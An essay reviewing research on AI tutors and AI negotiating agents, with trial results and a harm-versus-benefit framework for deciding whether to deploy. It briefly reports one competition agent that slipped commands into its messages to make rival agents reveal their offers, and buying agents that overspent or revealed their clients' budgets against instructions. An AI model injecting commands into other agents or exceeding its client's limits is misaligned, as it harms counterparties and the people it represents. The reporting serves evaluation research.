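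The tutor needs theory of mind to infer this rule from the pupil's answers, and several explanations can fit the same answer. The pupil may know the proper method and have rushed, in which case she will probably get 2/3 + 1/4 right instead of writing 3/7. Or she may be treating fractions as scores, since someone who gets one question right out of two and then one out of three has got two right out of five. Another sum won't show whether she has that idea or is half-remembering a procedure, so the tutor would have to ask her what the 5 stands for.

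### Who makes the diagnosis

Khanmigo is an AI tutor that the education charity Khan Academy built to give hints and ask questions without supplying answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) paraphrases some of its conversations with pupils in Tennessee. In one, a pupil entered 48, Khanmigo asked how they got it, and the pupil typed "6 x 8". Khanmigo replied that this was the area of a rectangle and asked what comes next for a triangle. That looks like a good diagnosis from very little evidence. But the pupil answered "2 rectangles", and Khanmigo began asking about the sides of each rectangle. Oreopoulos and Low shortened the exchange, so it's unclear whether the pupil had misunderstood triangles or Khanmigo had misunderstood the pupil.

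Some of the better results come from systems in which people or ordinary software did much of the diagnosing. Oreopoulos and Low summarise a 2025 trial by Google and the maths platform Eedi in five British secondary schools. When a pupil's answer to a diagnostic question revealed a misconception, the platform opened a chat with a tutor it presented as human. In some sessions a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others a model drafted them for an expert to check. Pupils did at least as well with the messages the model drafted. The trial is good evidence that a model can help correct a misconception the platform has already found, provided an expert can stop bad replies.

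*StudentBench* (2026) left more of the diagnosis to the model. Students preparing for the GRE, an American test for entry to graduate school, received AI tutoring, human tutoring or none. Both the human and AI tutors saw which questions a student had got wrong on a first test, but not the questions on the final one, and had to work out for themselves why the student had made those mistakes. The two kinds of tutoring produced equivalent gains. The gains alone don't show whether the models diagnosed about as well as the human tutors did, or whether good general teaching on the topics a student had got wrong was enough.

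### Simulated students

When a model plays the pupil, developers can choose the pupil's false rule and check whether the tutor finds it. But the simulated pupil has to be wrong in the way a real one is. With the rule above, it should answer 2/4 to 1/2 + 1/2, keep the rule when the tutor only states the correct method, and start to doubt it when a sum comes out smaller than one of the fractions added. Developers train models to give correct answers and to please people, so a model in this role might accidentally give the right answer or say it understands after the first hint, either of which would make a poor tutor look good.

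Real pupils also write much less than a model probably would. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages that 563 pupils in the Tennessee trial sent to Khanmigo during maths exercises.

| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer and the like | 12.6% |
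| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

About one in seven real pupil messages explains the pupil's thinking, so a simulated pupil who does this in every message is unrealistic. One real pupil told the AI tutor Khanmigo to just give the answer because there was no point in trying again after getting it wrong. A tutor has to notice discouragement as well as faulty arithmetic, and testing it on a simulated pupil who never gives up can't show whether it notices discouragement.

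Researchers could run a stricter check by adapting a method from the work on simulated therapy clients. They would give the model a real pupil's first ten answers and see whether its later mistakes match hers better than they match another pupil's. This would test whether the simulation reproduces her particular misconceptions or just produces plausible errors.

### Better practice, worse exams

A tutor can raise a student's marks during practice and still leave her knowing less. The best-known evidence is *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, published in PNAS in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In autumn 2023 the researchers ran four 90-minute sessions with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised on set problems, then sat an exam without books or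 laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others used GPT Base, a plain chat with GPT-4 told to act as a tutor. The rest used GPT Tutor, which also had the solution to each problem, a list of common student mistakes written by the school's teachers, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Each tutor's score in the table is the average score of the classes without AI plus that tutor's estimated effect.

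| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. The difference in exam scores between classes that used GPT Tutor and classes without AI could easily be due to chance.

The pupils' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" When the researchers sent that message repeatedly for each problem, GPT Base was right only 51 per cent of the time. But wrong answers don't seem to be the main reason for the drop. For a problem that GPT-4 always got right, the researchers' estimates imply that GPT Base raised practice scores by 36 percentage points but did not raise scores on the matching exam problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used it as a crutch. If so, a more accurate model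 would not fix this, and might make copying more tempting.

GPT Tutor prevented the harm, but the trial can't show which of the tutor's safeguards did so. Restricting help is also not always better. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam. The tutor raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations, a unit based on the spread of students' scores. Students who could use it freely did better than those who had to read on their own first. That restriction delayed the help, whereas GPT Tutor's instructions changed the kind of help pupils got.

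### Feeling understood and feeling that one understands

A clear explanation can make it seem that the tutor understands the student and that the student understands the material, even when neither does. A model can give the standard explanation of common denominators without knowing anything about the student, and she can follow each step without being able to do the next sum alone. If she says it makes sense, a sycophantic tutor will congratulate her and move on.

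Teachers may also be susceptible to the first half of the illusion. In *Educators’ Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, people with teaching experience compared text-only tutoring by models and by humans on school maths problems, without knowing which was which. They rated the models higher on engagement, empathy, conciseness and scaffolding (supporting a pupil so that she can take the next step herself). The biggest difference was in empathy, where 80 per cent of the raters preferred the model more often than the human. A tutor could score well on all four qualities and still address a misconception the pupil doesn't have.

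In two experiments, researchers measured what students learned and asked them about it. Bastani and colleagues surveyed their students after each session. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compared students who could use AI during a learning session with students who could not.

| Students with | Test results, compared with no AI | What the students believed |
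|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | Worse | That they had done no worse and learned no less |
| GPT Tutor | About the same | That they had done better |
| AI in *Experimental Evidence* | Better | No more than students without AI thought they knew |

In the last of these experiments, students without AI improved by 1.02 standard deviations over the session, and access to AI increased that gain by about a quarter. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores. No one broke the rules in the second session.

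Students sometimes overestimate what they learn from AI and sometimes underestimate it, so their impressions are a poor basis for choosing a tutor. A school that relied on a student survey would have been pleased with GPT Tutor, which added nothing to exam scores, and might have dropped the AI in *Experimental Evidence*, which helped.

Even a correct answer right after the tutor's explanation can overstate what a student has learned. Oreopoulos and Low describe a small experiment with one class in which AI help made students more likely to get the next question right. On a short test a week later, the estimated benefit was small and too uncertain to rule out no effect.

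### Lessons built around the tutor

The most encouraging school trial took place in Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms. The researchers randomly assigned half of the classrooms to use Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Gemini. Teachers were to use it in two of the four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. They introduced the topic, had pupils work in pairs with Gemini, led a class discussion and then summed up.

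Gemini raised pupils' scores by 0.258 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval ran from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote the tests and calculated the scores without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

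Pupils who were already good at maths gained more. The effect rose by 0.195 for each standard deviation increase in a pupil's first score, which implies a gain of only about 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below average. Google suspects that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers held weaker pupils back. This could explain why they gained less even though they presumably have more misconceptions for a tutor to find, since a pupil who struggles to read the tutor's question can't benefit from a good diagnosis.

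Google calls the programme integrated and says the teachers were as essential as Gemini. Pupils in the other classrooms had no Gemini lessons, so they also missed the devices, the paired work on them and any excitement they caused. Their teachers received the same training, so the training can't explain any difference between the groups. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4 per cent of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2.1 per cent, but a guiding question can still address a mistake the pupil didn't make.

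University teachers got a similar result when they designed their own uses of AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) compared changes from past results in classes with and without these designs. Students' scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised exams taken with pen and paper. Good human tutoring programmes achieve about the same gain, but this one came from redesigning the course as well as from the model.

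### Tutors that students hardly used

The Tennessee trial tested the effect of simply making a tutor available during lessons. Over two school years, Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned one or two grades in each of 18 middle schools to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The pupils were behind in maths and already received extra teaching every day. The other grades kept their usual mix of teachers and practice software.

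Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The implied gain was 0.14 for pupils who took part for the whole second year. Both results are close to the gains expected from other research for the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without the AI tutor, Khanmigo, which may therefore have added little or nothing.

Khanmigo had few chances to do more because pupils seldom wrote to it. Almost all of them (96 per cent) messaged it at least once, but the median pupil did so in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but use did not detectably change. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was ready for a keen student, but that most students don't use it that way. A pupil who never says she is confused resembles the silent listener in Moore and colleagues' persuasion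 game.

Younger children used AI even less in the two trials reported in *Access is Not Enough* (2026). Nearly half of those left to work alone with an AI literacy platform never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Encouragement from a human tutor added one to four minutes. Oreopoulos and Low report that the extra use did not raise achievement.

Students may use a tutor more if it seems more human. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes an Arizona school district that gave 6,000 middle schoolers a maths tutor called Goblins, which could talk to them through a cartoon version of their own teacher. About half solved at least two problems a week with it, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. The researcher Jing Liu thinks the talking avatar helped draw students in. But students who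 chose to practise more might have done better anyway, so the study can't show that Goblins raised their scores.

### A fall in grades that the tutor's replies can't explain

Liu also led a randomised trial at the University of Maryland, with a much worse result. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, October 2026) covered 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Half the instructors gave their students an assistant based on GPT-4o that could draw on the course materials. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Recorded participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but this estimate was less statistically certain.

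Few students used the assistant, so bad teaching, or students relying on it as the Turkish pupils relied on GPT Base, is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, quotes the full paper's figure that only about 15 per cent of students with access ever tried it, and around 40 per cent of those had a single session. To account for the whole 0.29 fall, these students would have had to lose an average of about 1.9 standard deviations each, which would take a typical student down to roughly the bottom 3 per cent.

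The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* adds that the findings held even for students who had access to the assistant but never used it, so confusing replies can't explain their results. Access might have changed how instructors ran their courses, for example if they set fewer online quizzes. With only 15 instructors on each side, differences in teaching or marking could also have produced some of the gap by chance. A tool can affect a class without every student using it, so Bartanen's view that the low use is reason enough to dismiss the findings seems too strong. However, the trial provides very little evidence about how good the assistant was at tutoring.

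The assistant wasn't set up to do much tutoring either. Only two instructors had it in the mode that guides students towards an answer at the end of the term. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in 73.8 per cent of their requests, and for feedback on their own work in 0.7 per cent. A request for information reveals little about what a student has misunderstood, so the assistant rarely had anything to diagnose.

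### Testing the tutor's grasp of the student

All these trials compare whole programmes, so a gain or loss may come from the teachers, the amount of practice or the way students are marked. Such comparisons are enough for a school deciding whether to buy the same programme for similar pupils. They are less useful to a school that wants pupils to work alone instead of in teacher-led lessons like those in Sierra Leone, or to anyone who wants to know whether a model that is better at diagnosing what students believe would teach them better.

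Researchers could test whether a better understanding of the individual student improves learning by varying only what the tutor is told about the student. Every student would have the same model, exercises and teacher. For some students, the tutor would get an accurate description of the false rules they follow, written by an experienced teacher. For others, it would get a general list of common mistakes, like the one in GPT Tutor's instructions. For the rest, it would get nothing and have to make its own diagnosis. If students learned as much with the general list as with the accurate description, understanding the individual student better would add little to learning. If the accurate description helped more, comparing those students' results with the results of the unassisted tutor would show how close its own diagnosis came to the experienced teacher's.

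Researchers could also measure diagnosis directly by having the tutor record, before each new problem, its prediction of the pupil's answer. Predicting a good student's answers is easy because most of them are correct. But a tutor that correctly predicts the answer 3/7 for 2/3 + 1/4 has probably identified the pupil's mistaken rule, which is to add the numerators and denominators separately. The tutor would still have to choose a reply that changes the pupil's mind, and a test taken without help a few weeks later would show whether it had.

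## Negotiation: experiments with measurable payoffs

Researchers can score a negotiation as soon as the two sides agree, because it ends with a price and a list of terms. Finding out whether a tutor has taught a student anything can take weeks. In a typical negotiation experiment, each negotiator gets a private table showing what every possible term is worth to them, and the researchers count the points or money each side ends up with.

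### A polite and expensive compromise

A negotiator has to infer what the other side cares about most, the worst offer it would accept, and what it believes about her. Suppose a café owner is buying an oven from a dealer, and they have to agree on the price and delivery date. The table shows how many points each term is worth to each side.

| Term | Café owner | Dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Price: $5,000 | 20 | 0 |
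| Price: $5,500 | 10 | 40 |
| Price: $6,000 | 0 | 80 |
| Delivery: 1 week | 80 | 0 |
| Delivery: 3 weeks | 40 | 10 |
| Delivery: 5 weeks | 0 | 20 |

She is losing customers every day and cares mostly about delivery, while he cares mostly about price. But each assumes the other shares their priorities. She thinks rushing the delivery would hurt him as much as it would help her, and he thinks paying the full price would hurt her as much as it would help him. They compromise on both, get 50 points each and thank each other. If she had paid $6,000 for delivery in one week, they would have got 80 points each. Neither finds this out, because neither can see the other's column.

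She could have told the dealer that she was in a hurry, but he might then have held out for more. Yang and Nyarko (2026) point out in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* that both sides share the gains from openness, while the person who opens up bears the risk alone. Her decision therefore depends partly on what she thinks he believes about her (a second-order belief). If he already thinks she is desperate, she has little to lose by admitting it.

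Suppose each side also has another offer worth 30 points, and so would reject any deal worth less. A dealer who thought the buyer would accept anything might insist on $6,000 and five weeks, terms worth zero points to her, and lose the sale.

People often miss good deals too. Yang and Nyarko cite Thompson and Hrebec's meta-analysis of 32 studies, which found that when both sides wanted the same outcome on an issue, they failed to get it in one in five agreements.

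### Following the conversation

An early test, *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), used 395 conversations in which two people posing as campsite neighbours divided up food, water and firewood. After each round, a model had to say how each camper ranked the three items and how each thought the other ranked them. These beliefs can change. In one conversation, a camper says he really needs food, then offers to settle for a single pack of it if he gets all the firewood.

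GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got the campers' beliefs completely right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for people. It was right throughout a whole conversation only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for people. Without step-by-step reasoning, it scored 58 per cent when a single multiple-choice question covered all three items but 17 per cent when it had to rank them, so its low scores partly reflect trouble with the format. This was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and it only read other people's negotiations and did not take part in them.

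Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message*, had models negotiate to test whether a model works out what its partner wants or only keeps track of what its partner has said. They wrote 40 scenarios about job offers and supply contracts, each with five issues and five options per issue. Both sides wanted the same thing on one of the issues. Models from two unnamed families held 160 negotiations and reached agreement in 96 per cent of them, in about six turns on average.

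Each scenario had only 3,125 possible packages of terms, so the researchers could compare every deal with all the alternatives. The table compares the agents' deals with a package picked at random from those both sides would accept.

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| No way to improve it for one side without hurting the other | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Share of the available joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
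| Best outcome on the issue where both sides agreed | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The agents did reliably better than chance only on joint value. They missed the best outcome on the shared issue in about three-quarters of deals. In the meta-analysis, people missed such outcomes in one-fifth of deals, although those studies used different exercises.

Li and colleagues then showed one model the finished transcripts and asked it what the partner wanted. It named the partner's top priority 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing, and was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In a further test, they had the model act as an outside reader with assigned interests. Its accuracy was 67 per cent when those interests matched the partner's and 52 per cent when they were reversed. The transcript was the same both times, so the model was partly projecting its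 assigned interests onto the partner, much as the café owner and the dealer did. Changing the tone of the partner's messages shifted accuracy by only about five percentage points.

The model was better at second-order beliefs. It correctly predicted what the partner thought the model's top priority was 72.5 per cent of the time, although the partner was right only 51 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents follow the conversation much better than they follow the partner's thinking. This comparison is less convincing than the projection test, because the same model answered for both sides. It may have predicted the partner's answer well only because it would have drawn the same conclusion from the same transcript.

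Pairs that read each other more accurately also reached only slightly better deals. The more accurate half of pairs lost 20.0 per cent of the joint value, compared with 21.3 per cent for the less accurate half.

### Using what the agent knows

If misreading the other side were the main problem, an agent should do better once it is told the other side's priorities. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. They had two agents, both running on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, bargain over ten terms of a car sale, including the price, colour and warranty. They scored each side's deal from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal deal).

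When only the seller received a summary of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average score rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the summary clearly didn't help the seller much. Informed agents mostly understood what they had been told, since their written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities by halfway through the negotiation. But sellers tended to offer what they thought the buyer wanted without getting anything important in return. The final price depended far more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

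This resembles the gap between explicit and applied theory of mind that Yuling Gu and colleagues found with their SimpleToM stories, but it was harder to close. In Gu's study, a reminder helped a model use what it had already said about Mary. Cosentino and colleagues made agents name a concession and a demand before every offer, but the deals became no more efficient. Informed agents also failed more often to reach a deal, in 20 per cent of negotiations instead of 13.

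Other models bargain much better. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much two negotiators in a job-offer exercise gained together compared with walking away, as a share of the most they could have gained. Pairs of business students captured 87 per cent, two copies of GPT-5 captured 96 per cent, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 captured 80 per cent. The researchers then added one module that tracked the other side's preferences and another that planned each round. Claude's share rose to 90 per cent, while GPT-5's barely changed. Language models are evidently not bound to make poor deals, and some can improve a lot with help.

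Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, tested a simpler kind of help, in which the model wrote down before each turn what it and its partner might believe, want or feel. The scenarios included negotiations and conflicts, such as two friends on a cold camping trip with one blanket. On the hardest scenarios, this raised a small model's score for achieving its goals from 5.3 to 5.9 out of 10. Hwang and colleagues then simulated how conversations would continue after different guesses about these mental states, and trained the model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the guesses and replies that led to the best outcomes. Its score rose to 6.3, and its relationship with its partner also improved.

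These scores are weaker evidence than payoffs because another model assigned them. They also mainly measure cooperation, because they are averages for two copies of the same agent and the training favoured outcomes that suited both sides. The researchers also paired trained agents with a larger, untrained partner. With training, Qwen2.5-7B's own goal score in these pairings rose from 3.8 to 4.1, but a smaller model's fell from 3.6 to 3.5. The untrained versions used for comparison also wrote down mental states.

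### Warm agents and dominant agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest of these experiments, a competition led by MIT. The 253 participants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other over a tenancy, a job and the sale of a chair, in about 120,000 negotiations.

Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals and left the other side more satisfied. In the tenancy and job negotiations, they also earned more points overall. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned less and more dominant agents earned more. A warmer agent can earn less per deal and still earn more overall because it closes more deals. For example, a warm agent that earns 50 points a deal and closes nine in ten negotiations averages 45 points, while a cold one that earns 60 and closes seven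 in ten averages 42.

People trust a warm chatbot more, and a friendly manner evidently also helps when the counterpart is a model, as it was here. However, the researchers did not assign warmth at random, so participants who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways too.

The overall winner told its agent to prepare thoroughly, including by analysing the other side's likely priorities. The agent ranked near the top for the value it created, the value it claimed and the other side's satisfaction. The agent that claimed the most value instead slipped commands into its messages that made opposing agents reveal what they were willing to offer. Its opponents' satisfaction was among the lowest in the competition.

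### Agents that buy and sell for consumers

A consumer who lets an agent handle a purchase can lose money if the seller's agent negotiates better or if her own doesn't follow her instructions. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models as buyers and sellers of real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents received the retail price. The buyer's agent also received its budget, and the seller's agent received an estimate of the wholesale cost.

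The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and compared other pairings with a baseline in which two copies of it negotiated with each other. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1 to 2 per cent more, and sellers with a weaker agent received 7 to 14 per cent less. The average price was about $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect property sales.

Some agents also broke their instructions by going over their buyer's budget. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 12 per cent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6 per cent, and most of the newer models in less than 3 per cent. Others paid more than the retail price after the seller asked for their budget and then used it as a target. Their instructions told them to keep the budget private unless necessary, and an agent that reveals a large one has failed to account for how the seller will use it. Going over budget is a different kind of failure, which better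 theory of mind would not necessarily fix.

Agents with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, with a gap of almost nine percentage points between the highest and lowest budgets. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to agents settling too early when they can afford the asking price. Part of the gap may arise because a buyer on a tight budget can only accept a deal with a large discount.

### Agents that bargain for real people

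In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each agent had $100 to spend. Nobody could intervene once trading started. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

Anthropic ran the market four times, but only one run counted for real. In two of the runs, a random half of the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was only $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku.

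People represented by the weaker agent mostly did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair, and people represented by Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from the four markets without telling them which models were involved. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

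The survey had so few participants that at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so it could have missed a moderate preference. Participants also ranked whole bundles of goods, and getting the right book may matter more than saving $2.45. But they could compare all four markets, whereas a real customer would see only one deal, so someone who received $38 for the bike would have no way of knowing that $65 was possible.

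People's preferences are also a doubtful guide to which kind of help works best. In Zhu, Thain and colleagues' *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three for a cash bonus. They could use an AI adviser in one game, a coach that commented on their planned offers in another, and a delegate that traded for them in a third. The adviser was the favourite of 44 per cent and the delegate of only 19 per cent. Yet only groups with access to the delegate gained more than groups without AI, and that result was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Many people would reasonably give up some money to stay in control, but they can't weigh that choice properly without knowing how much they would lose.

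### The deal nobody sees

A patient knows whether she feels better and a student can take an exam, but a negotiator's client rarely sees the better deal she missed. The café owner got her oven at a discount from a pleasant dealer, so she has no reason to complain. Researchers can calculate what she lost only because they set the payoffs for both sides, and in a real negotiation nobody can see both.

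Small losses are especially hard to notice and can add up. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that companies can use agents to bargain with suppliers they could not afford to deal with individually. An agent that regularly concedes too much would do so with every one of those suppliers.

An experiment by Yang and Nyarko revealed some missed deals. In it, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half the pairs, after the two sides had agreed on terms, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in private and proposed a new deal, which replaced the old one only if both accepted. They did so 87 per cent of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added terms that people's own agreements almost never contained.

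The timing may explain why people were willing to be open. Once the price is fixed, the café owner can admit that she is in a hurry without giving the dealer a reason to raise the price. People in these groups were also more satisfied with the final deal, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. *Project Deal* showed that satisfaction can be misleading, but both sides choosing the new deal over the one they already had is stronger evidence that they had missed a possible improvement.

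A negotiating agent also has to understand both its client and the other side. One *Project Deal* agent bought its client the exact snowboard he already owned. It had guessed his taste correctly but failed to work out that he wouldn't want a second one. A therapist or tutor is supposed to use their understanding of a person for that person's benefit, but a negotiator may use it against the other side, who did not choose the agent and may not know how capable it is. A higher score for the dealer's agent can therefore mean a worse deal for the café owner.

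### Winning without theory of mind

The dealer could do very well without understanding the café owner. If he demands $6,000, refuses to move and splits the difference on delivery, he gets 90 points, ten more than in the deal that gives them both 80. She gets only 40, but accepts because her other offer is worth 30. Some experiments suggest that agents can succeed in similarly crude ways. The first price mentioned strongly influenced the car negotiations, and one competition entry claimed the most value by tricking its opponents. OpenAI's o3 also persuaded people while asking them almost nothing about what they wanted.

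The dealer's tactic works only because of her limit, which he doesn't know. If her other offer were worth 45 points, she would walk away and leave him with his own alternative, worth 30. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes a similar drawback. Agents that chose their offers by calculating probabilities gained the most, but others often rejected those offers, which could do harm among people who have to deal with each other again.

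An agent can therefore do without much theory of mind when it haggles over one price with a stranger. When there are several issues, it has to find out what the other side cares about, but sometimes it can simply ask. GPT-4.1 did this in Yang and Nyarko's experiment, where both sides had a reason to answer honestly. The café owner has a reason to hide her hurry until the price is settled, so the dealer's agent would have to infer it from what she asks for and what she gives up. It would then have to ask for $6,000 in exchange for quick delivery, instead of giving her that for nothing.

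## Deciding whether to deploy

The café owner can decide whether to let an agent bargain for her oven without settling whether the agent has theory of mind. She needs to know how often it will make a mistake, whether she would notice in time, and how well she would do without it. A clinic or school has to answer the same questions about a chatbot that talks to patients or pupils.

### A better system that does more harm

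A rough estimate of the harm a system will do multiplies five quantities:

expected harm = cases × share relied on × error rate × share of errors unnoticed × severity

Even when someone relies on a reply, people can still notice a mistake in it before it does damage, for instance when a friend objects. The share unnoticed is the proportion of these mistakes that nobody notices in time.

The numbers below are invented. They describe two versions of an advice service with 10,000 cases a year, and every harmful error counts as equally severe.

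| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share relied on | 20% | 80% |
| Error rate | 10% | 4% |
| Share of errors unnoticed | 50% | 90% |
| Harmful errors | 100 | 288 |

The newer version is wrong less than half as often but does almost three times as much harm, because more people act on its replies and fewer of them spot its mistakes. With the same users, its error rate would have to fall to about 1.4 per cent to bring harmful errors back to 100.

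Anyone who would rely on either version is still safer with the newer one, which harms 3.6 per cent of the people who rely on it, compared with 5 per cent for the older one. The newer version harms more people in total, 288 instead of 100, because 8,000 people rely on it instead of 2,000. Whether this increase is bad depends on what the additional 6,000 people would have done without the newer version.

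A model's error rate can also affect how much people trust it. People generalise from the answers they have seen, so if a model gets better at explaining anxiety, they may trust it more on medication, where it may be no better than before. A lower error rate is therefore not enough to show that an upgrade will reduce harm.

### Compared with what

Suppose a correct reply that someone relies on scores 1 point and a harmful error scores −10. Replies that nobody relies on and mistakes caught in time score zero. For comparison, suppose a human counselling service sees the same 8,000 people who would rely on the newer version. Its advice is wrong 3 per cent of the time, and half of those mistakes are caught in time.

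| | People helped | Harmful errors | Net points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Older version | 1,800 | 100 | 800 |
| Newer version | 7,680 | 288 | 4,800 |
| Human counsellors | 7,760 | 120 | 6,560 |

If these people would otherwise get no help, the newer version is clearly worth releasing, even though it does the most harm of the four. If all 8,000 would otherwise have seen a counsellor, releasing it loses 1,760 points. The gain and the loss cancel out when about 73 per cent of them would have seen a counsellor and the rest would have seen nobody.

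The severity of harmful errors can also reverse the conclusion. If each one subtracts 30 points instead of 10, the newer version scores −960 and the older one −1,200, so no help is better than either.

The realistic alternative to an AI therapist is often no help at all. Limbic, whose therapy product clinicians rated above human therapists, is about to offer telephone therapy to older Americans. Its chief executive, Ross Harper, told City AM that the shortage of mental health professionals is particularly hard on older people. He has a product to sell, but he also said that AI can help only if there is clinical evidence, oversight by clinicians and accountability for results.

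Comparing a product with no help at all sets a low bar, and is sometimes the wrong comparison. The Turkish pupils who practised with only books and notes did better in the exam than those who also used GPT Base. A health service that buys a chatbot may also hire fewer counsellors, which would make the alternative to the chatbot worse than it was before the purchase.

An average gain can also hide a group that loses. If *e* is the newer version's error rate for some group, each reply that the group relies on is worth, on average,

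(1 − *e*) − 10 × 0.9*e* = 1 − 10*e* points

At 4 per cent, that is a gain of 0.6, and at 15 per cent it is a loss of 0.5. A service could therefore help most of its users while harming those with psychosis or mania, since simulated patients with these conditions got the worst replies in tests. That is a reason to screen those users out and find them other care, as the Therabot trial's researchers did, but not necessarily to withdraw the service from everyone.

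### Evidence for each role

Test scores are the easiest evidence to collect. Saxena and colleagues recommend that evaluators report explicit and applied accuracy separately, treat tracking changing beliefs as a separate skill, and show which failures go away with reminders, examples or extra training. Knowing which failures a reminder fixes could help a buyer, since a developer can build reminders into a product. But these scores don't measure any of the five quantities in the formula. Gong and colleagues want evaluators to have the model take part in the conversation and to judge it by what matters in that task, such as whether the user's problem gets solved.

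The table sets out what a buyer could reasonably ask for in each role.

| | Therapist | Tutor | Negotiator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied score | Does its reply change once it has recognised a risk? | Can it predict the pupil's next mistake? | Does it get something in return for what the other side wants? |
| Test in the role | Simulated patients, including some who hide symptoms, then a trial against the care people would otherwise get | An exam without the tutor, some weeks later | Bargaining with known payoffs, so that missed deals show up |
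| Reliance | Do clients act on a reply before asking anyone else? | Do pupils question a wrong hint? | Can clients tell a poor deal from a good one? |
| Supervised start | Clinicians read the conversations | Teachers see the chats and the pupils' work | The client approves each deal |
| Incidents to report | Self-harm, worsening delusions, missed crises | False rules taught, distress ignored | Budgets exceeded, private limits revealed |

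Reliance is the hardest of these to measure. A tutoring company could plant a few wrong hints, count how many pupils object, and correct the hints afterwards. But nobody should plant bad advice in a conversation with someone in crisis. Researchers could instead ask volunteers to pick out the bad replies in a transcript, though a calm volunteer will probably catch more of them than a distressed client would.

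Published frameworks cover some of the evidence needed to decide whether to deploy. The clinical schemes VERA-MH and SIM-VAIL test a chatbot in its intended role with simulated patients, so they can estimate how often it fails but not how real people use its replies. OpenAI's tests on conversations with distressed users also don't measure whether users check what ChatGPT tells them, and OpenAI chose both the conversations and the standard for a good reply.

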